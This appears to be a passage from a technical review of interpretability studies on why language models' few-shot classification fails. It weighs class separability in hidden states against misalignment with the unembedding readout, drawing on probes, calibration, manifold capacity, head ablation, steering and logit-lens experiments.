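(Cho, Inoue and colleagues say that contextual calibration rotates the boundary. It would do so if it multiplied the scores, but it multiplies the probabilities, which only moves the boundary, as the inequality for Zhao and colleagues' method shows.)

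They then varied the number of demonstrations for OPT-2.7B on five datasets. As they added demonstrations, the overlap between the classes stayed high and roughly constant along the label probabilities but fell considerably under Hidden Calibration. The demonstrations were helping to separate the classes, but the model's own readout gained almost nothing from this.

Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Llama and Gemma models, where extra demonstrations improved alignment and barely changed separability. The studies used different models and measures, and the overlap between nearest-average scores can keep falling after a probe's accuracy has levelled off. OPT-2.7B is also unusually bad at using demonstrations. Its average score under ordinary prompting fell from 34.5 with no demonstrations to 29.0 with eight.

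The best direction also depends on the dataset. Four of the datasets have the same three labels, "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so Cho, Inoue and colleagues could compute class averages on one dataset and use them on another. Averages from a dataset's own prompts improved on ordinary prompting by about 37 to 39 points for restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and financial news, and by 12 points for tweets. Swapping averages between restaurant and laptop reviews kept 21 to 29 points of that gain. Every other swap gained less than 10 points, and three did slightly worse than ordinary prompting.

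OPT-2.7B places "positive" in different parts of the space for laptops and for financial news, so no fixed readout would fit both well. This suggests that correcting one pair of unembedding vectors once would not solve the problem.

### The advantage of extra labels

A new classifier has an advantage over the unembedding because it learns from labelled examples of the task. On TREC, which has six classes, Hidden Calibration used 96 labelled queries, while the ordinary prompt contained four demonstrations. Some of its 40-point gain may come from those labels rather than from information in the hidden states that the unembedding didn't use. A fair comparison would include the same labelled examples in the prompt.

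Cho, Inoue and colleagues tried this with OPT-2.7B on four datasets. They gave Hidden Calibration 1 to 128 labelled queries per class, and ordinary prompting the same number of demonstrations, up to four per class. Hidden Calibration did better even with one query per class, and ordinary prompting didn't improve with more demonstrations. This partly answers the objection, but the count excludes the four demonstrations in each labelled query's prompt. A model that gets worse with demonstrations is also a weak baseline.

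Gundem and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the labels in the prompt. They use some of the demonstrations as a shorter prompt and the rest as queries with known labels. With four demonstrations, there are 12 ordered pairs that can serve as the shorter prompt, and each leaves two queries, which gives 24 training cases. These cases are far from independent, so the method also penalises corrections that differ greatly from the model's original scores or give different answers under different short prompts.

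Supervised calibration outperformed the other calibration methods on nine datasets with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. At least part of the lost accuracy is therefore recoverable without new labels. But the method corrects the label scores, so it can't test for information outside them. Applying the same approach to hidden states would test the readout explanation more cleanly than Hidden Calibration does. The linear learners of Xiong and colleagues come close to this test, but they didn't use the state that the unembedding takes as input.

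How much the labels alone help depends on the task. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave simple classifiers the same examples as the prompts of three language models. They picked the training examples most similar to each test item. The classifiers had no access to the language models' hidden states and worked instead on vectors from Sentence-BERT, a separate and much smaller model that turns sentences into vectors.

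On AG News, logistic regression trained on ten examples reached 88% accuracy, the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and copying the label of the most similar story gave 85%. A classifier may therefore need only the labels and any reasonable description of the text to do well on AG News. On SST-2, logistic regression reached only 73%, compared with 90% for Llama and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, so the language models' higher accuracy must come from knowledge beyond the labeled examples. Prompting can also be less accurate than a simple classifier. On the Implicit Prompts dataset, logistic regression reached 78%, Llama 71% and Qwen-7B-Chat only 50%.

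Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, built classifiers from the class names alone, without labelled examples. They ran a name such as "France" through the model, recorded the output of one attention head, and used it as the direction for that class. They tested whether descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" lay along the direction for the correct class. In one version, they also trained a small linear map to push the class names further apart.

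With Llama 3-8B, this version, which bypasses the readout, beat the model's own answers on four of eight tasks and did worse on the other four. Its accuracy was 74% against the model's 49% on fruits, but 54% against 68% on emotions. One of its four wins, on countries, was by only 0.1 points. The comparison favours the new classifier because the figures come from the best attention head for each task, and choosing that head requires labelled data. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the results bear only indirectly on few-shot learning.

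### Comparisons on newer models

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It compared minimal prompts, in the style of the original GPT-3 experiments, with prompts that describe the task and list the labels.

Two demonstrations per class improved accuracy and stability more consistently than any other remedy tested. Calibration without demonstrations gave similar but smaller gains. On SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.5 points higher than demonstrations, but on AG News it scored 8 points lower. Using both added little, which suggests they fix largely the same errors. If so, much of the benefit of demonstrations in these models comes from a better threshold.

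Pecher and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hidden states of each layer, using each dataset's whole training set. From the middle layers onwards, the classifiers did well on the three text-classification datasets, but still slightly worse than ordinary few-shot prompting, which used the unembedding and two demonstrations per class. This is very different from the results with Llama 2 and OPT.

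The classifier used hidden states from the plain prompts, while the method it was compared with also had demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't quite test the readout explanation. It does show that newer models' ordinary answers can be accurate enough to leave little for a new classifier to recover. The classifier was also non-linear, although Pecher and colleagues call it a linear probe, so its accuracy doesn't measure linear separability.

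The results also partly support the geometric explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of classifier was about 10 points less accurate on hidden states from minimal prompts than on those from full instructions. The minimal prompts left less usable information in the hidden states, so replacing the readout could not have recovered all of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuned models can also lose accuracy at the output. In *Beyond Generative Decoding*, Wen and Tan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, audio and video, to rate sentiment on a scale from −3 to 3. One version wrote the number as text, and the other computed it with a small network from the last token's final hidden state. Both used the same base model, data and adaptation settings. The version that wrote the number as text had more than twice the average error of the other. But the two versions were trained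 separately, so their hidden states also differed. The result shows that the choice of readout matters during fine-tuning, but it does not show that the model's hidden states already contained the better ratings before fine-tuning.

Bhatia and colleagues tried to separate these two things in their 2023 work on a system called TART. They split the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and prompting into two parts. The representation part is the accuracy that fine-tuning gains over a linear classifier on the original model's vectors. The reasoning part is the accuracy this classifier gains over prompting. But this definition of the reasoning part includes every failure to use the vectors well, whether in the unembedding or in an earlier layer.

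### What a successful probe shows

Even with a fair number of labels, a successful classifier may have learned the task from those labels instead of finding an answer that the model had already computed. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The representation can't encode random labels as a meaningful property, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real task than on the control task.

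A control that changes the labels works for words because the same words recur in the test data. Film reviews don't recur, so held-out testing already rules out plain memorisation here. A more useful control keeps the labels and changes the representation. Narnoli and Surdeanu got 73% accuracy on SST-2 from Sentence-BERT vectors, which is a rough baseline of this kind. Only accuracy well above that is evidence about the language model specifically.

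*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. A large enough network with random weights turns its input into so many different features that some weighted sum of them can reproduce almost any smooth property of the input. In a simulation, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt passed two hidden coordinates through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network, so the probe's success alone couldn't show which network had learned anything.

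They propose three further tests:

- **Reverse prediction** asks how much of the variation in the features the property explains, instead of how well the features predict the property. In the simulation, the share was about 20% for wide random networks and nearly 100% for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.
- **Spectral concentration** asks whether the property accounts for the directions in which the features vary most.
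- **Out-of-distribution generalisation** asks whether a probe trained under one set of conditions works under another, such as pictures in a different style.

Trained vision models fell between the two extremes. They had more structure than a random network, but the properties the probe recovered did not dominate their features.

Few-shot classification doesn't require a property to dominate the hidden states, so the first two tests are stricter than necessary here. In the earlier calculation with $\Delta = 3$ and $D = 50$, the class explains only about 4% of the variation, yet 16 examples per class are enough for 87% accuracy. Hidden Calibration's successes are also better evidence than those of a probe trained on thousands of examples, because averages over 16 examples barely reveal a weak direction.

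Hidden Calibration does less well on the third test because its averages transferred poorly between datasets with the same labels. The classes were separable within each dataset, but OPT-2.7B doesn't seem to have one general direction for "positive" that its readout missed.

Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the last token's hidden state at every layer, and it distinguishes whether a separating boundary exists from whether the model uses it. It also compresses each state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before training, which limits what the probes can learn.

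Testing whether the model uses the information a new classifier finds in a middle layer requires an intervention, because many later components take the hidden state as input. No intervention is needed at the last layer, because any information the classifier finds there that is orthogonal to the label direction had no effect on the choice between the labels, although earlier layers could have aligned it with that direction.

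## Whether examples make the classes more separable

Yang and colleagues found that demonstrations hardly change how well a probe separates the classes, and the alignment explanation relies heavily on this result. Three other groups found that demonstrations make the classes more separable. The experiments differ in what the researchers varied, which hidden states they used and how they measured separability:

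| Study | What varied | Hidden states | Measure | Effect of demonstrations on separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Number, choice and labels of demonstrations | Last token, all layers | Held-out probe accuracy | Almost none |
| Kirsanov and colleagues | Type of prompt; number, choice and labels of demonstrations | Sentence average and last token, all layers | Manifold capacity | Rises |
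| Cho, Inoue and colleagues | Number of demonstrations | Last token, final layer | Overlap between class scores | Rises |
| Xiong and colleagues | Labelling rule and number of demonstrations | Sentence tokens, final layer | Manifold capacity and signal-to-noise ratio | Rises for strong directions only |

### How a probe can miss a change

Probe accuracy can stay high while manifold capacity changes a lot, as in Chun and colleagues' true-or-false task. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread in each of 100 dimensions, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between their averages divided by that spread. The best flat boundary classifies a share $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ of new states correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now project the states onto a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, as in the thought experiment behind manifold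 capacity. The spread in each direction stays the same, but the distance between the averages shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/100}$. The best possible accuracy is then about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k}{100}}\right).$$

Solving for $k$ gives the number of dimensions that still allow 95% accuracy:

| $\Delta$ | Best accuracy in all 100 dimensions | Dimensions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
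| 4 | 97.7% | 68 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 30 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 17 |

Doubling the distance from 4 to 8 raises the probe's accuracy by about two points but cuts the number of dimensions to a quarter. Manifold capacity would have different values because it requires perfect separation of a finite sample, but it also keeps rising when a probe's accuracy is almost at its maximum.

According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), capacity rises when class manifolds become smaller or lower-dimensional. It falls when the centres of different classes point in similar directions, or when the classes vary along parallel directions. These properties can all change without changing how the probe classifies any test sentence. Yang and colleagues may have seen such a change, because the effective dimension of the hidden states fell as they added demonstrations.

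However, not all of the probes can have been close to 100% accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, even Hidden Calibration did only slightly better than guessing on RTE, so a probe there should have had room to improve. Averaging may have hidden some gains, since a six-point gain on one of six datasets adds only one point to the average. The CB results are also noisy, because its public validation set has just 56 items, half of which are used to train the probe.

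A more sensitive test would vary the number of labelled hidden states used to train the probe. If demonstrations make the difference between the classes more prominent, a probe should need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, even if its final accuracy stays the same. Hidden Calibration comes close to such a test because it uses few labels, and it showed a benefit from demonstrations in OPT-2.7B.

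### Sentence states and last-token states

Kirsanov and colleagues measured both the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over the query sentence's tokens, excluding the rest of the prompt. A prompt could improve what the model extracts from the sentence, what reaches the last token, or both.

In Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations raised the capacity of the sentence averages in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32. The written instruction had much less effect there. At the last token, however, the instruction raised capacity above that of a query-only prompt from about layer 8 onwards, and demonstrations raised it further.

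Soft prompts outperformed demonstrations but left the sentence averages in the earlier layers unchanged, with no peak around layer 12. This suggests that a model can classify well without reorganising its sentence representations, at least for a familiar task such as sentiment classification.

Kirsanov and colleagues also measured how separable the classes of one task were when the demonstrations were of another, for instance sentiments in a prompt about topics. These demonstrations still raised the capacity of the sentence averages, though by less than demonstrations of the matching task. At the last token, they raised capacity in the earlier layers, but adding more of them lowered it in the later layers. The final layers seem to make the classes of the prompted task more separable and other classes less so. The difference between the two kinds of demonstrations came from how the variation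 within each class lay relative to the class's centre, not from smaller class manifolds, since dimension fell with both kinds.

Yang and colleagues also measured the last token and compared few-shot prompts with the query alone, so the choice of token doesn't resolve the conflict with their results. The choice matters more for the comparison with Xiong and colleagues, who measured the sentence tokens. In Kirsanov and colleagues' experiments, the sentence averages had almost the same geometry whether the demonstrations had correct labels, letter codes or shuffled labels, so the geometry depended more on seeing similar sentences than on seeing their labels.

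If this also holds for Xiong and colleagues' prompts, hundreds of sentences about everyday morality might make the strongest directions more prominent regardless of the scores. Capacity would then rise for component 1 and stay low for component 512 even if the model learned nothing from the scores. A good control would be to measure the capacity of the component-1 classes in prompts whose scores follow component 512. If it rose just as much, the scores would not be the cause.

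### Varying the task and varying the prompt

Capacity barely differed between Kirsanov and colleagues' good and bad prompts for one task, but it tracked accuracy across Xiong and colleagues' labelling rules. Both results can be true of the same model, as an invented example with three tasks and three prompts per task shows. Each cell gives the capacity and then the accuracy:

| Task | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
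|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.059, 95% | 0.062, 85% | 0.059, 75% |
| Medium | 0.039, 80% | 0.042, 70% | 0.039, 60% |
| Hard | 0.019, 65% | 0.022, 55% | 0.019, 45% |

The correlation between capacity and accuracy is 0.83 over all nine cells, the same as in Xiong and colleagues' experiment with eight models, but it is exactly zero within each task. Prompts 1 and 3 have the same capacity for a given task, but their accuracies differ by 20 points.

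Researchers would conclude that geometry limits accuracy if they varied the tasks, but not if they varied only the prompts. In this example, capacity accounts for 69% of the variation in accuracy, all of it from differences between tasks. With three tasks of similar difficulty, the share would be close to zero. How much of few-shot failure is due to geometry therefore depends on the range of tasks and prompts in the experiment.

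This reconciles Xiong and colleagues' results with Kirsanov and colleagues' comparison of lucky and unlucky demonstrations. It doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues saw no change in separability when they added demonstrations. Kirsanov and colleagues also kept the task fixed while adding demonstrations, and found that capacity rose along with accuracy. The low sensitivity of probes is the more likely explanation for that conflict.

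### Changing the labels

Changing the labels in the demonstrations tests both explanations, because the sentences and their true classes stay the same. Kirsanov and colleagues compared the correct emotion words with two alternatives. One replaced the five emotion words with abstract letter codes. The other kept the words but reassigned them consistently, so that joyful sentences might always be labeled "Anger".

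| Labels | Capacity of sentence averages | Last-token capacity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | High | High | High with enough demonstrations |
| Letter codes | Similar | Much lower | Needs more demonstrations |
| Shuffled words | Similar | Similar | Low |

With shuffled words, accuracy was low whether the original or the shuffled label counted as correct. The answers followed neither labeling consistently, much as in Krishna Kumar's experiment with flipped sentiment labels. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the classes are intact and that readout misalignment prevents the model from overwriting its existing associations.

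The experiment rules out overlapping classes as the main problem, but it doesn't show where the translation from class to word fails. Capacity doesn't measure whether the model has learned the new names, because it depends only on which sentences are grouped together, and shuffling the five names leaves the groups unchanged. A model that had fully learned the new names could therefore have the same capacity as one that had learned none of them.

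The letter codes are better evidence for the geometric explanation. The model, sentences and classes were the same, yet last-token capacity and accuracy both fell. Kirsanov and colleagues accept that the lower capacity explains the lower accuracy, but causation may also run in the other direction, as with Xiong and colleagues' correlations. If the model hasn't inferred which letter stands for joy, it has no clear answer that would separate its hidden states near the output.

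Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with symbols, such as "@" for "negative" and "#" for "positive". Accuracy fell, and they attribute the drop to weaker alignment. Alignment still rose in the later layers, but the rise was smaller and came later than usual.

They again translated the strongest directions of variation in Llama2-70B into words. On SST-2, "positive" appeared at layer 25 of 80, but "@" didn't appear until layer 41. At layer 80, "positive" remained, but neither symbol did. On SNLI, "False" appeared at layer 24 and the symbols at layer 45, and both kinds of label remained in the final layers. The model apparently represents the answer by its ordinary label first, then converts it to the symbol late and incompletely.

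Both groups therefore find that unfamiliar labels cause problems at a late stage. In Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment, the sentence averages were much the same for all three kinds of label, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the familiar answer emerged well before the symbol. They disagree about what goes wrong at the last token, which Kirsanov and colleagues attribute to lower capacity and Yang and colleagues to weaker alignment.

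The measurements are compatible with both accounts. Kirsanov and colleagues didn't measure alignment, so it may have fallen along with capacity when they used letters. Yang and colleagues didn't measure capacity, and their alignment scores also depend on geometry. The experiments also used different models and different numbers of labels (five in one, two to six in the other). Measuring capacity, alignment and labels-only accuracy on the same prompts with letters and symbols would settle much of this disagreement.

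### Separating tasks instead of classes

Some studies of geometry measure the separation of something other than classes. In *From Compression to Expansion* (titled *From Compression to Expression* in the conference version), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined how well a model's hidden states separate different tasks. Their main model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, with 15 demonstrations per prompt. The tasks included giving the next letter of the alphabet and converting a letter to upper case. For the query "c", the right answer is "d" in the first task and "C" in the second, and only the demonstrations indicate which task to do.

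For tasks $t$ and $t'$, let $\mu_t$ and $\mu_{t'}$ be the average last-token states, and let $\text{var}_t$ and $\text{var}_{t'}$ be the average squared distances from those averages. Jiang and colleagues added up the following ratio over all pairs of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \mu_t - \mu_{t'} \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio is low when prompts for the same task produce similar hidden states and prompts for different tasks produce distant ones. It fell through the early layers and rose in the later ones. Logit-lens accuracy began to rise at about the layer where the ratio was lowest. The ratio was lower with larger models and more demonstrations, and higher with incorrect demonstrations.

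This looks like Yang and colleagues' two phases. However, low ratios don't imply separable classes. If every query in a task produced the same hidden state, the ratio would be zero and the state would contain no information about the right answer. The later layers have to add the differences between queries, which increases the variation within each task.

The study does suggest why the choice of demonstrations matters less in longer prompts. Jiang and colleagues analysed a simplified model with one attention layer, in which the last token's new state is an average of $K$ contributions from the demonstrations and one from the query:

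$$h(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} a_i.$$

If the contributions are independent, the variance of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/(K+1)$. In DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the variance within each task fell at roughly that rate. Repeating the same demonstrations, which adds no independent contributions, improved neither the ratio nor the accuracy.

To the extent that this variance comes from the choice of demonstrations, using four times as many would halve the typical shift in the hidden state. Such a shift could move all the queries relative to the unembedding's fixed boundary without changing where the classes lie relative to one another. Good and bad sets of demonstrations would then produce very different accuracy with similar geometry, as in Kirsanov and colleagues' experiment. This is only a conjecture for text classification, because Jiang and colleagues worked with letters and lists.

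### The straightness of a sequence

Hosseini and colleagues calculated straightness from the steps between successive tokens in a prompt. If $x_k$ is the hidden state of token $k$ at some layer, the step to the next token is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the bend between two steps is the angle

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}\right).$$

They averaged this angle over a sequence and calculated how much it had decreased since the first layer. In Gemma-2-27B, the paths for 600 natural passages became much straighter in the middle layers than those for the same passages with their tokens shuffled. In the grid task, the correlation of 0.87 between straightness and prediction seems to rest on averages for only five context lengths. With five points, a correlation that high just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

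In few-shot tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the path through the repeated formatting between question and answer became straighter with each added example, but the path through the answer did not. With riddles, the answer path was less straight for the eighth example than for the first. The few-shot analysis used only prompts that the model answered correctly. It therefore shows that learning from examples can succeed without straighter paths, but it doesn't compare successful prompts with failed ones.

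Straight paths don't guarantee separable classes. The paths for a good and a bad review could both run straight from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), and then no readout could tell the reviews apart at the end. Crooked paths could still end far apart, on the correct sides of the label boundary. Hosseini and colleagues also found that longer contexts lowered the effective dimension of the paths, but each measurement covered seven consecutive hidden states, not a class or all the queries together.

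### The same accuracy with different geometry

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that two ways of learning the same task equally well did not produce similarly tight classes, which suggests that tighter classes aren't necessary for high accuracy. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, which can be plotted as a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". Llama3-8B learned the task either from labelled examples in its prompt or by having its weights fine-tuned on the same examples.

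Fine-tuning and in-context learning had similar accuracy on the full grid of 10,000 inputs as the number of examples grew to 200 per class, but their hidden states differed. Confavreux and colleagues calculated the cosine between the last-token states of every pair of inputs. After fine-tuning, the states in the middle layers collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. With in-context learning, the states remained varied throughout the network and kept much more information about the particular numbers. Inputs that appeared among the demonstrations also had noticeably similar hidden states, whatever their class. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between the two methods.

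Yang and colleagues proved that accuracy can't exceed separability, so the final hidden states must have been at least as separable as the accuracy indicates under both in-context learning and fine-tuning. In-context learning reached this separability without the strong clustering by label that fine-tuning produced. Accurate answers therefore don't require compact classes, although compact classes may make the answers more robust or more confident. Fine-tuning did give higher confidence with the same number of examples.

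The order of the labels could still make in-context learning fail. When examples of the two classes strictly alternated, the model gave every query the label that came next in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues didn't report whether the hidden states still separated the true classes in these prompts. Checking this with a probe would be a good test of the two explanations because the cause of the failure is known.

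They also repeated the fine-tuning with the unembedding matrix frozen, and the hidden states still collapsed by label. Only weights in earlier parts of the network changed, so learning to produce the right words for a fixed readout was enough to reorganise the classes.

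## Whether the fault lies in the unembedding or in the layers before it

The unembedding is the same for every prompt, so demonstrations can improve alignment only by changing the hidden states. A failure that looks like a readout problem may therefore begin much earlier in the network.

### Alignment as a relation

Readout alignment is a relation between the hidden states and the unembedding. As the two repairs of the four-state example showed, we can't determine from a single prompt whether the hidden states or the unembedding is at fault.

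Comparing several prompts can show that the fault lies before the unembedding. Suppose a model classifies reviews under three prompts, and its hidden states separate good reviews from bad ones perfectly under each prompt, but in a different direction. The average hidden state of the good reviews minus that of the bad ones is (2, 0) under the first prompt, (−1, 1.7) under the second and (−1, −1.7) under the third. A label direction ranks the two averages correctly if its inner product with this difference is positive. The three differences add up to zero, so the three inner products do too, and they can't all be positive. For any two prompts, some label direction ranks the averages correctly under both, but no fixed unembedding does so under all three. The only solution is to change the earlier layers so that the differences point in similar directions.

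Outright conflict is less likely in thousands of dimensions, but a fixed readout still can't align fully with class directions that differ between prompts. If 100 prompts separated the classes along 100 perpendicular directions, the best common label direction would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them.

If one new label direction repaired every prompt for a task, we could reasonably blame the unembedding, but if each prompt needed its own direction, the fault would lie in the earlier layers for putting the classes in different places for different prompts. For OPT-2.7B, Hidden Calibration's results suggest that the earlier layers are at fault, because class averages from laptop reviews were of little use on financial news with the same labels. That comparison was between datasets, though. The equivalent test for unstable few-shot prompts would be to fit a classifier to the hidden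 states from one order of the demonstrations and apply it unchanged to those from another.

The two explanations still differ, but mainly in the kind of repair needed. A linear map just before the unembedding is enough when classes are misaligned, but when they overlap, an earlier layer has to extract more information about the query.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. Each head produces a vector, which the layer adds to the token's hidden state, so researchers can disable, or ablate, a head by setting its output to zero. Yang and colleagues did this with two kinds of head.

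One of their example prompts shows how both kinds of head work: "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:". A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, so at the final colon it attends to "Answer". An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. At the final colon, it attends to "negative", which followed the earlier colon, and copies information about that label into the hidden state.

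Previous-token heads and induction heads can work together as a circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked to in-context learning. A previous-token head records at "negative" that a colon came before it. An induction head at the final colon then finds the tokens with that record. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. This rule can't classify a review by itself, because in most prompts both labels have followed a colon. To favour the right label, the heads have to give more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query.

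Yang and colleagues scored every head on how strongly it showed each attention pattern and disabled the top 10% of each kind. As a control, they disabled an equal number of random heads from outside both groups. The results for Llama2-70B with eight demonstrations, averaged over six datasets, were:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Separability | Alignment of the label direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | High | High |
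| Previous-token heads | 33.11% | Much lower | Mean-based and composite scores lower, others little changed |
| Induction heads | 2.50% | Nearly unchanged | Much lower on every score |
| Random heads | 79.13% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Previous-token heads therefore mainly affect separability, and induction heads mainly affect alignment. The other six models gave similar results.

The scoring rule explains much of the difference in accuracy, so the accuracies alone don't show that alignment matters more than separability. Random labels would score about 39% on these datasets, so 33.11% is roughly what we would expect from a model that still answers with labels but has almost no information about the query. With an accuracy of 2.50%, only about 6% of the model's answers were labels, if those labels were right as often as random ones. Much of the damage from disabling induction heads must then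 be stray-token error. The scores for the label direction also fell, so the model probably got worse at choosing between labels too, but we would need accuracy among the labels alone to know by how much.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment without demonstrations. Disabling induction heads then had almost no effect, since there were no labels to copy. Disabling previous-token heads still lowered separability and every alignment score, so these heads evidently help the model represent the query, whatever comes before it. This result confirms that accurate answers need separable classes, but it doesn't show how often ordinary few-shot prompts fail because their classes aren't separable.

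In another test, each query was the name of a famous person, the label was one of six professions, and none of the four demonstrations had the same label as the query. Disabling induction heads still worsened alignment, but disabling previous-token heads now lowered accuracy more. An induction head can't copy "singer" from a prompt that doesn't contain it, but it can copy information about "actor" and "writer", which may help later layers narrow the answer to a profession.

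The experiments have two weaknesses. First, the random heads weren't matched to the others by layer. Previous-token heads are concentrated in the early layers, where disabling a head affects every later layer, so some of the loss may come from these heads' position rather than their function. Second, the induction score measures only how much a head attends from the final colon to the demonstration labels, so it picks out any head that reads the labels, even one outside the two-step circuit. If all of these heads relied on previous-token heads to find the labels, disabling the previous-token heads should have lowered all the alignment scores too, but it didn't.

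### Denoising and steering

Yang and colleagues also raised logit-lens accuracy by keeping only the ten directions in which the hidden states vary most. They describe this as denoising the hidden states, but we could equally call it a change to the readout. Let $m$ be the average hidden state and $P$ the projection onto the ten directions. The score of token $v$ becomes

$$E_v \cdot \big(m + P(h - m)\big) = (P E_v) \cdot h + E_v \cdot (m - Pm).$$

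We would get the same answers by leaving the hidden states alone, replacing each row of the unembedding with its projection, and adding a constant for each token. We can therefore repair this misalignment by changing either the hidden states or the unembedding.

The number of directions needed depends on the task. With two labels, keeping a single direction sometimes worked at least as well as keeping all of them. On TREC, which has six labels, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer. This makes sense because the averages of six classes generally span five dimensions. In all the models, denoising helped less on judging whether one statement follows from another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the combined meaning of two statements is harder to compress.

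Denoising has an advantage over most replacement classifiers as evidence about the readout. It uses no labelled examples, so the extra accuracy can't come from a classifier that has learned the task from them. But the method finds the ten directions from many queries at once, which a model answering a single prompt can't do.

Steering changes the hidden states at an earlier layer. A task vector, also called a function vector, is taken from prompts with demonstrations and makes a model do the task when added to the hidden states of prompts without them. Yang and colleagues built one for each dataset by averaging each induction head's output at the last token over 50 prompts with eight demonstrations, then summing the averages. Adding this vector to each hidden state at layer 30 of 80 substantially raised Llama2-70B's accuracy on other queries without demonstrations.

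The vector is the same for every query, so it contains no information about any particular one. The model must have computed the differences between queries without help from demonstrations, which supports the alignment explanation for prompts without demonstrations. However, the result doesn't show what kind of alignment failure the vector repaired. A constant vector added just before the unembedding can correct only stray-token and threshold errors. When the vector is added at layer 30, the fifty layers after it can respond to it differently for different queries.

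### Answers that the logit lens can't find

If steering works by improving alignment, we might expect the logit lens to find at least traces of the right answers in the unsteered model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each function vector was the average hidden state over prompts with correct demonstrations minus the average over prompts without demonstrations.

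Nadaf counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the steered answers were correct. The logit lens succeeded if, at some layer, it ranked the correct token among the top ten for more than 10% of the unsteered queries. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

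In the base version of Llama, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the logit lens ranked that capital in the top ten for at most 5.6% of the queries. Nadaf had expected the opposite, that the lens would find answers steering couldn't produce.

Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the logit lens was scored on the next token only. Even after steering, the lens gave the capital for at most 7.8% of queries at any layer. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction. If that layer was also checked after steering, as it was without steering, the steered model must usually have written something else before the capital. Three of the ten cases come from the task of naming a word's first letter, where a model that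 repeats the word also produces the right letter.

The three opposite cases are weak too. Two of them involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase, and for these Nadaf replaced the top-ten test with a choice between positive and negative. Guessing would normally score far above the 10% threshold.

Nadaf then checked whether better decoders could find the missing answers, starting with a tuned lens, which adjusts an intermediate hidden state to resemble the final one before applying the unembedding. It recovered only one of the 14 cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed. (The main table counts ten such cases.) But this version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it couldn't perform the rotation that a misaligned readout may need. In the original four-state example, rescaling the coordinates would not help, because the label direction uses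 only the first coordinate and the classes differ only in the second.

The second decoder was a small neural network trained on the hidden states and tested on inputs it hadn't seen. Nadaf trained an identical control network on shuffled answers and counted a success only if the real network did clearly better. The decoder succeeded in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, its top-ten accuracy was 91%, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. The study didn't include an ordinary linear probe, which might also have found the information, so the results don't establish Nadaf's conclusion that the information in these cases was encoded nonlinearly.

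The other five cases don't show that the information was absent either. Three are about the colours of objects, and with only about eight possible colours, a network could score well on a top-ten test by listing common ones without using the input. The neural network also missed answers that were there. For plurals in both versions of Gemma, it scored 0%, while the logit lens scored at least 80%. It may have failed because most of the plurals in the test never appeared as answers in its training data.

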